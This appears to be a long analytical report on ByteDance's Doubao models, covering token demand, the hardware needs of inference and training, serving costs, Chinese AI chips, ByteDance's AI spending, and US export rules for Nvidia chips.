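Revenue provides a separate check on outside customers' share of tokens. Excluding Seedance, the large-model business was bringing in about US$2 billion a year by mid-2026, or around 37 million yuan a day. Nearly all of this must come from businesses, because LatePost put the app's revenue at less than a million yuan a day. Volcano Engine quotes an average price of 1.96 yuan per million tokens for Pro, allowing for cached input. At that price, 37 million yuan buys about 19 trillion tokens, or 11% of the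 daily total in June. At the lighter Turbo version's price, which is half as much, the share would be 21%. Outside customers could account for half of all tokens only if they paid about 0.4 yuan per million on average, which would require most of them to use very cheap models or get steep discounts.

The two methods have different weaknesses but both point to a minority share, so ByteDance's own products probably generated most of the load. The same estimate limits how much outside agents could have contributed. Another 60 trillion tokens a day at 1.96 yuan per million would bring in about 118 million yuan a day, more than the whole large-model business earned. If agents caused most of the growth, many of them must have been used by ByteDance itself or run in products that it offers free or very cheaply.

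The Doubao app's share of the internal load is much less certain. LatePost puts the app's computing cost at roughly 1 billion yuan a month. That would cover about 33 trillion tokens a day if a million tokens cost 1 yuan to process, or about 110 trillion if they cost 0.3 yuan. The app could account for anywhere from less than a fifth to well over half of Doubao's volume. The rest of the internal load would come from sources such as the workplace software Lark, the coding tool Trae, shopping features in Douyin and the work of ByteDance's own engineers. ByteDance decides which model each of these products uses and how much free use to allow, so it has more control over this demand than over its customers' requests.

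ByteDance has since shifted its attention from chat to work. LatePost reported that the company began moving AI resources from mass-market products to business ones after its executives visited the American AI company Anthropic. In August it launched Doubao Work, a standalone office agent closely integrated with Lark, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI*. In September it was cutting the team responsible for Doubao's general chat strategy by about half, though it was still improving the chatbot, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026). About three million 50-step agent tasks a day would use as many tokens as 200 million text conversations.

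## How do the demands of inference on a chip differ from those of training?

Training and inference use the same basic arithmetic, but they strain different parts of the hardware. Training runs one long job across thousands of chips, so it needs fast links between them and few failures. Inference consists of many separate requests, and how fast a chip generates an answer depends mostly on how fast it can read its own memory. A chip unsuitable for training a large model can therefore still be useful for running Doubao.

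Li Yuxuan, head of AI infrastructure technology at the Chinese model developer ModelBest, went further. According to Lv and Chen, Li told Yicai that inference has looser requirements than training for interconnect (the links that carry data between chips), memory bandwidth (how much data a chip can read from its own memory per second) and software. The claim is true of interconnect when a model fits on one chip or a few, but it is wrong about memory bandwidth for text generation, and the evidence on software is mixed.

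### Training and inference step by step

A hypothetical model uses 20 billion parameters, or weights, to process each token, and each parameter takes up 8 bits, or one byte. The model runs on a hypothetical chip that reads 1 terabyte (TB) a second from memory and performs 200 trillion operations a second.

To run the model, the chip multiplies each parameter by a number that comes from the token and adds the product to a sum. That takes about 2 operations per parameter, or 40 billion per token. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter. The model first processes the token, which takes the same 2 operations as in inference. Tracing the error in its prediction back through the layers takes about 2 more, and calculating how to change each parameter takes another 2.

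Training this model on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The hypothetical chip would need about 190 years at full speed, and 10,000 of them would need a week, so companies spread the job over thousands of chips. Typically, groups of chips process different text and then average the changes they calculate before any of them continues. At 16 bits per number, a full set of changes to this model takes up 40 gigabytes (GB). The chips have to exchange data on this scale at every step, and all of them wait for the slowest.

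One failure usually stops the whole training job, and the chips have to go back to the last saved copy of the model and repeat the lost work. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's experience of a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs. If a job of that size saves a copy every 30 minutes, an average failure loses 15 minutes of work on every chip, or about 4,000 chip-hours, not counting repair time. Errors that don't stop the job can be worse, because a chip that silently miscalculates passes its mistake on to all the others. Wan and colleagues built a system that isolates faulty machines quickly and can save the model at every step. It kept a three-month ByteDance job on 9,600 GPUs doing productive work up to 97% of the time.

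Inference needs no such coordination between requests. If the hypothetical model fits on one chip, a company can run a copy on each of 10,000 chips and send each copy different requests. When a chip fails, the company loses only the answers in progress on it, and another chip can restart them. The company can also add chips from a new supplier a few at a time. Inference also needs less memory than training the same model, because training keeps extra records for adjusting the weights. According to Wan and colleagues, the records kept by Adam, a commonly used training method, take six times as much memory as the weights.

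### Prefill and decode

A language model answers a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before it. During both stages, the chip stores a key-value (KV) cache of intermediate results for every token, so the model doesn't have to process all the earlier text again for each new token.

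Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill. The chip reads each weight from memory and uses it for all the tokens in the prompt. On the hypothetical chip, reading the 20 GB of weights takes 20 milliseconds, but the arithmetic for a 4,000-token prompt takes 800 milliseconds. Faster memory would save almost nothing, while doubling the arithmetic speed would halve the time. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) compares prefill to training, which also processes many tokens in parallel.

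In decode, the chip must read all 20 GB again for every token of the answer, so a single request decodes at about 50 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token takes 0.2 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle 99% of the time. A 500-token answer takes 10 seconds, more than twelve times as long as processing the 4,000-token prompt, although it needs only an eighth of the arithmetic.

Li Yuxuan's claim about memory bandwidth is hard to reconcile with this. Li may have meant that inference can run on almost any chip, since a chip with slow memory still gives correct answers and a company can buy more chips to make up for the lower speed. But chips with slow memory produce fewer tokens for their price and power. The problem has also grown. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory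 bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

### Batching and the KV cache

Providers make decode more efficient by batching, or working on several requests at once. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for every request in the batch. With 100 requests, the arithmetic to produce one token for each takes 20 milliseconds, the same time as reading the weights. Up to that point, each added request adds almost no time. Beyond it, arithmetic limits the chip to a total of 5,000 tokens a second.

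The KV cache keeps real throughput well below that ceiling. Requests can share the weights, but each has its own cache, and the chip must read that whole cache to generate each new token. If the cache takes 100 kilobytes per token and each request has 4,000 tokens so far, each request adds 0.4 GB to what the chip has to store and read. The table shows the effect, assuming the chip can read and calculate at the same time without other delays.

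| Requests in the batch | Tokens a second, ignoring the KV cache | Tokens a second, with the KV cache | Tokens a second for each user, with the KV cache | Memory needed (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 49 | 49 | 20.4 |
| 10 | 500 | 417 | 42 | 24 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 25 | 40 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 1,667 | 17 | 60 |
| 200 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 100 |

With texts of this length, the hypothetical chip never reaches its arithmetic limit in decode. Even with an unlimited batch size, it would produce fewer than 2,500 tokens a second, because it would spend nearly all its time reading caches. It would run out of memory or answer each user too slowly long before it approached that rate. Long documents and agent tasks make these problems worse.

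Tests on real hardware show the same trade-off. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a system for running DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model, on Huawei's Ascend 910 chips. With 4,096-token prompts and a limit of 50 milliseconds for each new token, each chip handled a batch of 96 requests and decoded 1,943 tokens a second. With a 15-millisecond limit, the batch shrank to 8 and throughput fell to 538 tokens a second. A provider that wants its chatbot to generate text 3.3 times as fast therefore needs 3.6 times as many of these chips to decode the same number of tokens. Throughput was higher with shorter texts. When prompts and answers were 1,024 tokens each, a chip decoded 2,733 tokens a second within the 50-millisecond limit.

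Storing numbers in fewer bits also speeds up decode. At 4 bits per parameter, the hypothetical model would take up 10 GB, and a single request would decode at 100 tokens a second. Low precision is easier to use in inference than in training, because training makes many tiny changes to the weights that rounding can erase. On 16 benchmarks, the 8-bit version of DeepSeek-R1 running on Huawei's chips never trailed DeepSeek's own service by as much as one point, and it scored higher on several. A chip without fast low-precision arithmetic can still store the weights in fewer bits, but this does little to speed up prefill.

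### When the model does not fit on one chip

Many large models are too big for one chip, and the number of chips they need depends on how much memory each chip has. *The xPU-athalon* (2026), a comparison of AI accelerators, reports that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 needs from 2 to 576 chips, depending on the accelerator. When a model is split across several chips, each request depends on all of them and on the links between them.

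Mixture-of-experts models often leave much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused during inference. Each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and only a few of them process each token. This saves arithmetic but not memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. It also makes batching less effective, since each expert processes only part of the batch. *MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from ByteDance and Peking University, calculates the effect for Mixtral 8x22B, which uses about 39 billion of its 141 billion parameters for each token. On an Nvidia A100 with 16-bit weights, a batch of 156 requests, each contributing one token, would be enough to keep the arithmetic units busy in an ordinary model. In Mixtral, each expert would receive only 39 of those tokens on average and use at most a quarter of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

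Suppose the 20 billion parameters in the hypothetical example are the active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model with 200 billion in total. Its weights fill 200 GB, so the experts can be divided among ten chips with 20 GB on each. If a batch is large enough to use every expert, each chip again reads 20 GB for every new token, and the ten chips together need about 1,000 simultaneous requests to reach their arithmetic limit, the same number as ten separate copies of the smaller model. But tokens must now travel between chips to reach their experts and return in every layer.

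A model with 60 layers therefore needs 120 exchanges for each new token. At 10 microseconds each, they add 1.2 milliseconds to a 20-millisecond step. At 100 microseconds each, they add 12 milliseconds and cut throughput by more than a third, unless the chips can do other work in the meantime. Ma and Patterson point out that messages in decode are often small, so the delay before a message arrives matters more than the link's bandwidth. Training mostly needs high bandwidth.

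A company with slow links can avoid most of these exchanges by giving each chip six complete layers, so a token moves between chips only nine times. But the ten chips then work on each token one after another. With large batches, each chip takes 20 milliseconds to read its weights, so a token takes 200 milliseconds and each user gets 5 tokens a second instead of 50. Slow links are therefore acceptable when nobody is waiting for the output, as when summarising documents overnight, but not for a large mixture-of-experts chatbot.

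Communication between chips can take up much of the time even on fast links. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reports a test in which 288 processor dies, two to a chip, decoded a DeepSeek model at 2,400 tokens a second per chip. Sending tokens to the experts and collecting the results accounted for about 36% of the delay, even though Huawei designed the system's links for this kind of traffic. Li Yuxuan's claim about interconnect thus holds for small models and small groups of chips, but not for the largest models. ByteDance's research on serving mixture-of-experts models suggests that Doubao includes some of these largest models.

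### ByteDance's research on mixed hardware

No single chip is the best value for every part of inference. Zhu and colleagues compare several Nvidia GPUs by purchase price. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows the number of requests at which arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights for an ordinary model at 16 bits.

| GPU | Price (L20 = 1) | Memory bandwidth per unit of price (GB/s) | Arithmetic per unit of price (trillion operations/s) | Requests needed to use all the arithmetic |
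|---|---|---|---|---|
| L20 | 1.00 | 864 | 119.5 | 138 |
| L40S | 1.08 | 800 | 335.2 | 419 |
| H20 | 1.85 | 2,214 | 80.0 | 36 |
| H800 | 5.28 | 650 | 187.3 | 288 |

MegaScale-Infer, Zhu and colleagues' system, uses these differences during decode. A mixture-of-experts model alternates between attention, which relates a token to the earlier text, and the experts. Attention has to read the KV cache, so the system runs it on H20s, which offer the most bandwidth for the money. It runs the experts on L40S GPUs, which offer the most arithmetic for the money. Several H20s send their requests to the same experts, which makes the experts' batches larger. The system divides the requests into small groups and passes them back and forth between the two types of chip so that neither type sits idle.

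The researchers tested three models of 132 to 317 billion parameters on requests from ByteDance's own services, with a median prompt of 571 tokens and a median answer of 159. For the same hardware cost, MegaScale-Infer on mixed chips decoded up to 1.86 times as many tokens as TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving software, did on H20s alone. But mixing the chips may explain only part of this gain. In a separate test where every chip was the same older Nvidia model, MegaScale-Infer was up to 1.9 times as fast per GPU as TensorRT-LLM. The paper doesn't include a run of MegaScale-Infer on H20s alone, which would have separated the effect of the software from that of mixing the chips.

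*Taming the Chaos* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes HeteroScale, a ByteDance production system that runs prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. HeteroScale manages tens of thousands of GPUs, and the company's clusters include H20s and L20s. The best ratio of prefill to decode units ranged from 1:5 to 9:1, depending on the length of prompts and answers and the speed each service required. The system has to send the KV cache from a prefill chip to a decode chip, so it tries to keep them close together on the network. Placing them on different network switches cut the available bandwidth by about 20%.

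HeteroScale also adds and removes chips as traffic changes over the day. Services that used it had GPU utilisation 26.6 percentage points higher than services that didn't, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. Overall utilisation rose by only 8.6 points after the wider rollout. Both gains come largely from matching the number of chips to demand, so they are weak evidence for mixing different types of chip. The tests used a Doubao model, Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking, so the paper is a good guide to how ByteDance served at least some of its traffic in 2025.

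Later research is more cautious about splitting up the work. *Should You Split Decode?* (2026) names seven systems that separate attention from the rest of the model, including MegaScale-Infer, and argues that a gain in one deployment doesn't settle whether to split the work for future models and hardware. *OpWeave* (2026), which pairs H20s with the more powerful H100, similarly criticises MegaScale-Infer because its fixed split doesn't establish when mixed hardware lowers costs at all. *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) simulated chips specialised for each stage and found up to 2.06 times the throughput on agent tasks, but only when prefill made up most of the work.

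Doubao's agents may not meet that condition, because most of their input is probably cached. The chips can skip prefill for cached text, but they still have to store its KV cache, fetch it when the next request arrives and read it throughout decode. An agent-heavy load may therefore need more memory and faster data transfer, but less extra arithmetic than one would expect from the length of its prompts.

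ByteDance's software can already assign each type of chip the tasks that suit it, which makes a varied fleet easier to use. However, the chips named in these experiments all came from Nvidia and could run much of the same software. To split one request between an Nvidia chip and an Iluvatar chip, ByteDance would also have to make two sets of software store and transfer the KV cache in compatible ways. It would be simpler to have the new chips serve whole models on their own.

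### Video generation

Generating video depends much more on arithmetic than chat does. Most current video models use diffusion, which starts with random noise for the whole clip and removes some of it at each of many steps. At every step the model processes all the tokens in the clip together, much as a language model processes a very long prompt. The hypothetical chip reaches its arithmetic limit at 100 tokens per reading of the weights. *Video Killed the Energy Budget* (2025) puts the equivalent threshold on an Nvidia H100 at roughly 300 to 600 tokens, depending on the part of the model, while a clip of a few seconds usually has 10,000 to 100,000 tokens.

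*Kaleido* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight video models on two Nvidia GPUs with different types of memory, the H100 and the RTX PRO 6000. Arithmetic was the main limit on both chips for every model except Open-Sora, which treats space and time separately, as newer models no longer do. Attention took 68% of the running time on average. The computation it requires grows with the square of the number of tokens, so doubling a clip's length roughly quadruples that computation but only doubles the price under Volcano Engine's billing rule.

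The number of steps also affects how long a video takes to generate. Miao and colleagues report that models typically need 30 to 100 steps for a short video, and that one model, HunyuanVideo, can take more than 30 minutes to make a five-second 720p clip on an H100. Newer methods need only 4 to 10 steps. ByteDance used such methods in *Seedance 1.0* (2025), which made a five-second 1080p video in 41.4 seconds on an L20, a chip with less than a quarter of the H20's memory bandwidth.

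For the same money, an L40S offers about 4.2 times the arithmetic of an H20, while an H20 offers about 2.8 times the memory bandwidth. Chips bought for chat therefore tend to be a poor choice for video, and vice versa. Live video can be an exception. *StreamDiffusionV2* (2025), which describes a system for generating video as a continuous stream, found a case in which memory bandwidth was the limit even on an H100. But Seedance's business customers mostly order finished clips, so Seedance's growth should push ByteDance towards chips with cheap arithmetic, while chat and agents push it towards chips with large, fast memory.

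### Chinese chips and their software

The best published results for a Chinese chip come close to those of Nvidia chips from the same period. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* tested 256 Ascend 910 chips, using 96 for prefill and 160 for decode. Each prefill chip processed 5,655 tokens a second, against 6,288 for an H100 running SGLang, an open-source serving program. Each decode chip generated 1,943 tokens a second, against 2,172 for the H100. Huawei's chips were about 10% slower in both stages. The true gap could well be larger or smaller, because Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow optimised the software together, and the Nvidia figures come from other publications with somewhat different settings.

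Customers without that help may get much less from the hardware. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a version of it that processes images on a single system of 16 Ascend 910 chips, using software that Huawei offers for the serving program vLLM. The two models needed twelve source code changes before they worked correctly. Yu also had to switch off several features meant to increase speed, and a monitoring program restarted the service after crashes. The text model's throughput peaked at about four simultaneous request streams and fell at six or more.

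Yu's measurements are coarse and cover one system and one generation of software, and later versions may fix many of the faults. Yu also tested different models from those Huawei used. Still, Huawei's engineers managed batches of 96 requests on each chip of the same family, so software probably accounts for much of the difference. Li Yuxuan is right that inference needs fewer functions than training, since it never works backwards through the model. But it needs its own complicated software for batching, managing the KV cache and dividing a model among chips. ByteDance has the engineers to write such software and could spread their cost over tens of thousands of chips, so this is less of an obstacle for it than for a small customer.

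DeepSeek has shown how much specialist work can achieve. On 26 November 2026, it released new attention code for Huawei's more recent Ascend 950. According to Yicai's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips*, the code reached up to 98.5% of the chip's theoretical maximum. That figure is for one operation in prefill, the stage where arithmetic units are easiest to keep busy, so it is a poor guide to how fast the chip decodes.

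Neutral comparisons are scarce. MLPerf, the standard industry benchmark, could provide them, but *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) notes that the language-model results in MLPerf version 5.1 come mostly from Nvidia and AMD hardware. Comparable measurements are even harder to find for Iluvatar's and Kunlunxin's chips than for Huawei's. Huawei's results are a poor substitute because they also depend on the company's own links and software.

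## What does it cost ByteDance to serve Doubao?

LatePost estimates that the Doubao app used tens of millions of yuan of computing a day in May 2026 and earned less than one million yuan a day. ByteDance earns far more from selling businesses access to its models. Even so, it plans to spend several times as much on AI hardware in 2026 as its AI models earn. It relies on loans and profits from its older businesses to pay for the hardware.

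### The cost of a token

A company pays for a training run once, however many people use the model. LatePost's original report, *字节豆包日收入不足百万，Seedance毛利率达70%* (高 and 陈, 2026), cites an industry insider who put one full training run of the video model Seedance 2.0 at several hundred million yuan. Language models may cost three to five times as much in total, because they go through more versions. If a language model cost 1 billion yuan to train and then processed all of Doubao's 180 trillion daily tokens for six months, training would add only 0.03 yuan to the cost of each million tokens. Doubling the traffic would halve that amount.

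Inference costs don't shrink in this way, because every request takes up chip time. *字节开始跟你算账了* (黄, 2026) contrasts this with older internet services, where an extra user costs almost nothing, and concludes that large models have no economies of scale. This is slightly overstated, since more traffic can fill larger batches, which cost less per token. But once the chips are full, twice as many requests need about twice as many chips.

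ByteDance keeps paying for training because it keeps releasing models. Volcano Engine updates one version of Doubao two to four times a month, according to 张. ByteDance sets that schedule, but its users largely determine the inference bill.

The cost of inference follows from a simple formula:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of chip, server, power and hosting ÷ millions of tokens produced per hour

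A chip bought for 12,000 yuan, the average price that Huatai Securities gave for Iluvatar's inference chips, costs about 0.34 yuan an hour over four years of continuous service. If it produces 1,000 tokens a second, or 3.6 million an hour, the chip itself adds about 0.1 yuan to the cost of a million tokens.

The other costs matter more than the chip's price. The table assumes that each chip's share of the server and network also costs 12,000 yuan, and that power and hosting cost 0.50 yuan an hour. These are round numbers for illustration.

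| Costs included | Time in use | Tokens a second | Yuan an hour | Yuan per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 100% | 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Chip and server | 100% | 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Chip, server, power and hosting | 100% | 1,000 | 1.18 | 0.33 |
| Chip, server, power and hosting | 50% | 1,000 | 1.18 | 0.66 |
| Chip, server, power and hosting | 50% | 300 | 1.18 | 2.19 |

Some idle time is unavoidable. Tan Dai told Cheng (2026), in *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices, will decide the MaaS race*, that Seedance's load on weekdays is more than twice its load at weekends. Even if Seedance's chips ran at full capacity from Monday to Friday, they would average at most 86% of capacity over the week unless ByteDance gave them other work.

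A speed of 1,000 tokens a second is also optimistic for a flagship model on an inexpensive chip. Tan said a model is too slow for practical use if it takes more than 20 milliseconds, apparently per token. Even Huawei's much larger Ascend 910 reached only about half the assumed speed when it ran DeepSeek-R1 with a 15-millisecond limit. A smaller Doubao model could run much faster, and processing a prompt is faster than generating an answer.

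A low purchase price therefore doesn't guarantee cheap tokens. Nvidia's H200 costs about US$20,000, according to The Standard's *ByteDance plans to spend 160 b yuan towards AI infrastructure in 2026*, nearly twelve times as much as the chip in the example. If it produced twelve times as many tokens, the chip cost per token would be about the same. The H200's total cost per token could be lower even with less than twelve times the output, as long as its server, power and hosting cost less than twelve times as much.

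ByteDance rents most of its data-centre space, so hosting is a large recurring expense. ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026) cites the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate that the company occupies about 20% of China's data-centre capacity, mostly in buildings that other firms operate. That would be nearly 5 gigawatts across all its services, including Douyin.

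The chip's hourly cost also depends on the accounting period. Spread over three years, the 12,000-yuan chip costs 0.46 yuan an hour, and over six years it costs 0.23. 高 and 陈 point out that nobody has settled how quickly AI chips lose their value, so ByteDance's reported margins depend partly on the period it chooses.

### What the prices reveal about costs

All of Doubao 2.1 Pro's list prices, from 1.2 yuan per million cached input tokens to 30 yuan per million output tokens, are above the 0.66 yuan cost in the table. The output price is about 45 times that cost, but Volcano Engine may keep less than the difference because Pro may need more chips than the example assumes. ByteDance hasn't disclosed how many it needs. If producing 1,000 tokens a second took ten of the example's chips, a million output tokens would cost 6.6 yuan.

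Volcano Engine's average of 1.96 yuan for coding and agent work is an even worse match, because most of those tokens are probably cached input, while the table's figures are based on the chip producing every token.

Prices may also have little to do with costs. Tan told Cheng that Volcano Engine bases its prices on how much value the tokens create for the customer, rather than working backwards from a target margin. Volcano Engine also competes on price. It advertises Pro as nearly 80% cheaper to use than Anthropic's leading models, according to 证券时报. Tan also said that the company doesn't want growth without a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of a service. If that is true, its prices are above its running costs on average, but by an unknown amount.

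Only Seedance has a reported margin. 高 and 陈 put it at 70%, so servers and inference take about 3 yuan of every 10 that customers pay. They say the margin is high partly because many Chinese chips can run video models, which need less communication between chips than language models do.

### What the app earns

The app takes in less than a million yuan a day, mostly from commissions on about 10 million yuan of purchases that users make through it, according to 高 and 陈. That income is less than half a fen per daily user, while computing costs at least 10 fen per user.

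The cost figure is an estimate. LatePost worked it out from Volcano Engine's public prices, the gross margin on the Doubao models and the habits of the app's users, and left out the data centres that ByteDance built for training. A much higher estimate comes from the broker Guolian Minsheng Securities. In May it put the cost of providing Doubao free for a day at 132 million to 240 million yuan, based on the cheapest Doubao model, according to 龙, in *豆包正式推出收费版，三档定价、最高一年6000元，贵不贵？*

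The broker's range equals the price of 120 trillion tokens at 1.1 to 2 yuan per million. Volcano Engine's latest announced volume for all Doubao models at the time was 120 trillion, so the broker probably multiplied that volume by a list price. That would count outside customers' tokens as free use of the app and treat Volcano Engine's margin as a cost. LatePost's lower figure is more plausible, though it depends on a margin that outsiders can't check.

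ByteDance began charging for some use of the Doubao app on 24 June 2026. The three subscriptions cost 68, 200 and 500 yuan a month. The 68-yuan plan includes at least five times the free allowance for office tasks and "expert" mode, and the 200-yuan and 500-yuan plans include four and ten times the 68-yuan plan's allowance. Subscribers get Doubao 2.1 Pro, while free users get the cheaper Turbo version, according to 凤凰网's *一年6000块的豆包，凭什么让用户掏钱？* (2026).

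Without these limits, heavy users could easily cost ByteDance more than they pay. At Volcano Engine's average price for agent work, 68 yuan buys about 35 million tokens, enough for 16 of the 50-step agent tasks described earlier. Serving those tokens costs ByteDance less than that price, but an office worker could run several such tasks a day.

ByteDance hasn't disclosed how many people subscribe. *豆包收费背后* (路, 2026) reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that subscriptions would bring in US$101 million to US$1.5 billion a year (roughly 2 million to 28 million yuan a day) if 0.3% to 3% of monthly users pay. Only the top of that range comes close to the app's computing bill, and subscribers would add to the bill by using more computing power. ByteDance doesn't seem to expect subscriptions to cover the bill soon, since 黄 reports that the share of users who pay is not one of its main targets for 2026.

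### What businesses pay

According to a LatePost report cited by CnTechPost, Volcano Engine began 2026 aiming for more than 10 billion yuan in revenue from model-as-a-service (selling calls to its hosted models) and had raised that target by late March. In June, Cheng's interviewer suggested the latest target was 15 billion yuan. Tan confirmed an increase but wouldn't discuss the number.

By July, ByteDance's large-model business was reportedly earning revenue at a rate of US$4 billion a year (about 27 billion yuan), well above that target. Both figures could be right, because an annual rate projects recent sales over twelve months, while revenue for 2026 includes the weaker months at the start of the year. The higher figure may also include income from outside Volcano Engine.

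LatePost observed that Seedance's revenue of over 1 billion yuan a month roughly offset the computing cost of the Doubao app. But Seedance has its own computing costs. At a 70% margin, it would have about 700 million yuan a month left, enough to cover only around two-thirds of the app's computing cost. Seedance's growth had also slowed by June, according to 高 and 陈.

### The AI budget

The reported budget for 2026 has risen several times. In late December 2025, the Financial Times reported a preliminary plan for 160 billion yuan (US$23 billion) of capital spending, up from about 150 billion in 2025, according to investingLive's *ByteDance plans $23bn AI spending push for 2026* (2025). The plan set aside 85 billion yuan, or 53% of the total, for AI processors, according to The Standard's account of the same report.

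By May, ByteDance's planned capital spending for 2026 exceeded 200 billion yuan (US$30 billion), two people familiar with the matter told the South China Morning Post. One of them attributed the increase to ByteDance's growing commitment to AI and the rising cost of memory chips (Feng, 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*). Some of the extra money will therefore buy the same hardware at higher prices. Domestic chips received a larger share of the budget than before.

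Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that ByteDance was discussing a far larger sum, up to US$70 billion, which it described as more than double the 2025 total. That sum is more than triple the 150 billion yuan reported for 2025, so Bloomberg's sources may have included spending that the earlier figures left out. ByteDance was still only considering US$70 billion in September, according to Dina's *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* (2026). The 200 billion yuan figure for 2026 is better supported. For 2027, 丁's *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (2026) cites reports that AI spending could reach US$100 billion if business conditions stay good.

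These budgets are much larger than the cost of running the chatbot. Hardware worth 200 billion yuan costs 50 billion yuan a year if the cost is spread over four years. LatePost's estimate for the app comes to about 12 billion yuan a year, less than a quarter of that amount. ByteDance also has the hardware it bought earlier. The remaining capacity has to cover training, outside customers, ByteDance's other products and future growth.

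ByteDance can afford the Doubao app's losses. Its net profit fell by a single-digit percentage to US$20 billion in the first half of 2026, while revenue rose about 30%, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. Six months of computing for the app would cost about US$0.9 billion at LatePost's rate. The wider AI programme costs more. 凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026) puts the net profit margin at 16.7%, down from 21% in 2024, and attributes the decline mainly to AI investment.

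Lenders don't seem worried. In September, banks offered more than US$30 billion for a loan that ByteDance had first planned at US$20 billion, and ByteDance settled on US$29.6 billion. The initial interest rate was 0.68 percentage points above the benchmark, down from 0.85 on its previous offshore loan. So the supply of chips probably limited ByteDance's computing capacity more than money did.

### Signs of scarce capacity

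The most direct evidence of a chip shortage is a June LatePost article by 高 and 陈. They wrote that Doubao would use even more resources if ByteDance could get more Nvidia chips for training and Chinese factories could make more inference chips. If so, the announced token volumes understate demand.

Users have noticed limits as well. One blogger on the 68-yuan plan told 路 that the allowance for office tasks ran out after a few spreadsheets and took several hours to recover. The free version sometimes stalled at peak times and kept retrying. The stalling is a better sign of full servers than the low allowance, because a company with plenty of chips might still set low allowances to control its costs or sell more expensive plans. However, a software fault could also cause stalling.

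Price rises are ambiguous evidence of a shortage for the same reason. ByteDance changed the price of Seedance 2.0 three times in less than a month in the spring, and a 15-second video went from 0.65 yuan to about 5 yuan, according to 江 (2026), in *集体涨价，大模型开始找你“要钱”*. Volcano Engine's list price for such a clip at 720p is about 14 yuan, so the computing would cost about 4.3 yuan if the margin were 70%. The old price was therefore probably heavily subsidized, and the new one roughly covers the cost. ByteDance could have had good reason to end the subsidy even without a shortage. In mid-June it halved the price of a smaller version, Seedance 2.0 Mini, according to 华尔街见闻, the site that published 张's article.

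Restricted access can have other causes. Tan told Cheng that Volcano Engine had spent the time before opening Seedance 2.0 to business customers mainly on copyright protection.

The rest of the Chinese industry showed clearer signs of strain over the summer. In May, DeepSeek made a 75% discount on its V4-Pro model permanent, but on 6 August it said it would soon raise its prices substantially. *DeepSeek涨价后，用户还能买账吗？* (李, 2026) cites an executive at another AI company, who said the main reason for the increase was that everyone was short of computing power. Several cloud providers had raised prices for AI products by 5% to 34%, citing surging demand and more expensive hardware.

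## How far could Nvidia chips meet the demand?

ByteDance could bring far fewer Nvidia chips into China in 2026 than it wanted. It reportedly planned to spend US$14 billion on them that year, enough for about 700,000 H200s at US$20,000 each, but by November it had probably received about 10,000. The US government had licensed many more, but Beijing kept most of them out of the mainland. ByteDance could also rent more powerful Nvidia chips abroad, until a new US rule in November put that in doubt.

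### What ByteDance could lawfully buy

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to stay within the limits. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration stopped H20 sales too in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then assured Nvidia three months later that shipments could resume.

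In January 2026, the US government also eased its restrictions on selling the more powerful H200 to China. It had previously reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", so it refused nearly all of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with a case-by-case review for chips with a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second and a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is roughly a chip's arithmetic speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. The H20 and H200 are below both limits, but the B200, from Nvidia's next generation, is not.

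Under the rule, the exporter must show that the sale won't delay any American customer's order, and total shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of its shipments to US customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Exports to China from any other country still face a presumption of denial, so H200s, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, have to pass through the United States first. The US government collects a 25% tariff on them there, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That would be about US$5,000 on a US$20,000 chip.

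Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including ByteDance, but Beijing then restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on US technology. Beijing doesn't seem to have published these limits, so outsiders know them only from news reports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had received the first approvals. According to James, the US licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland.

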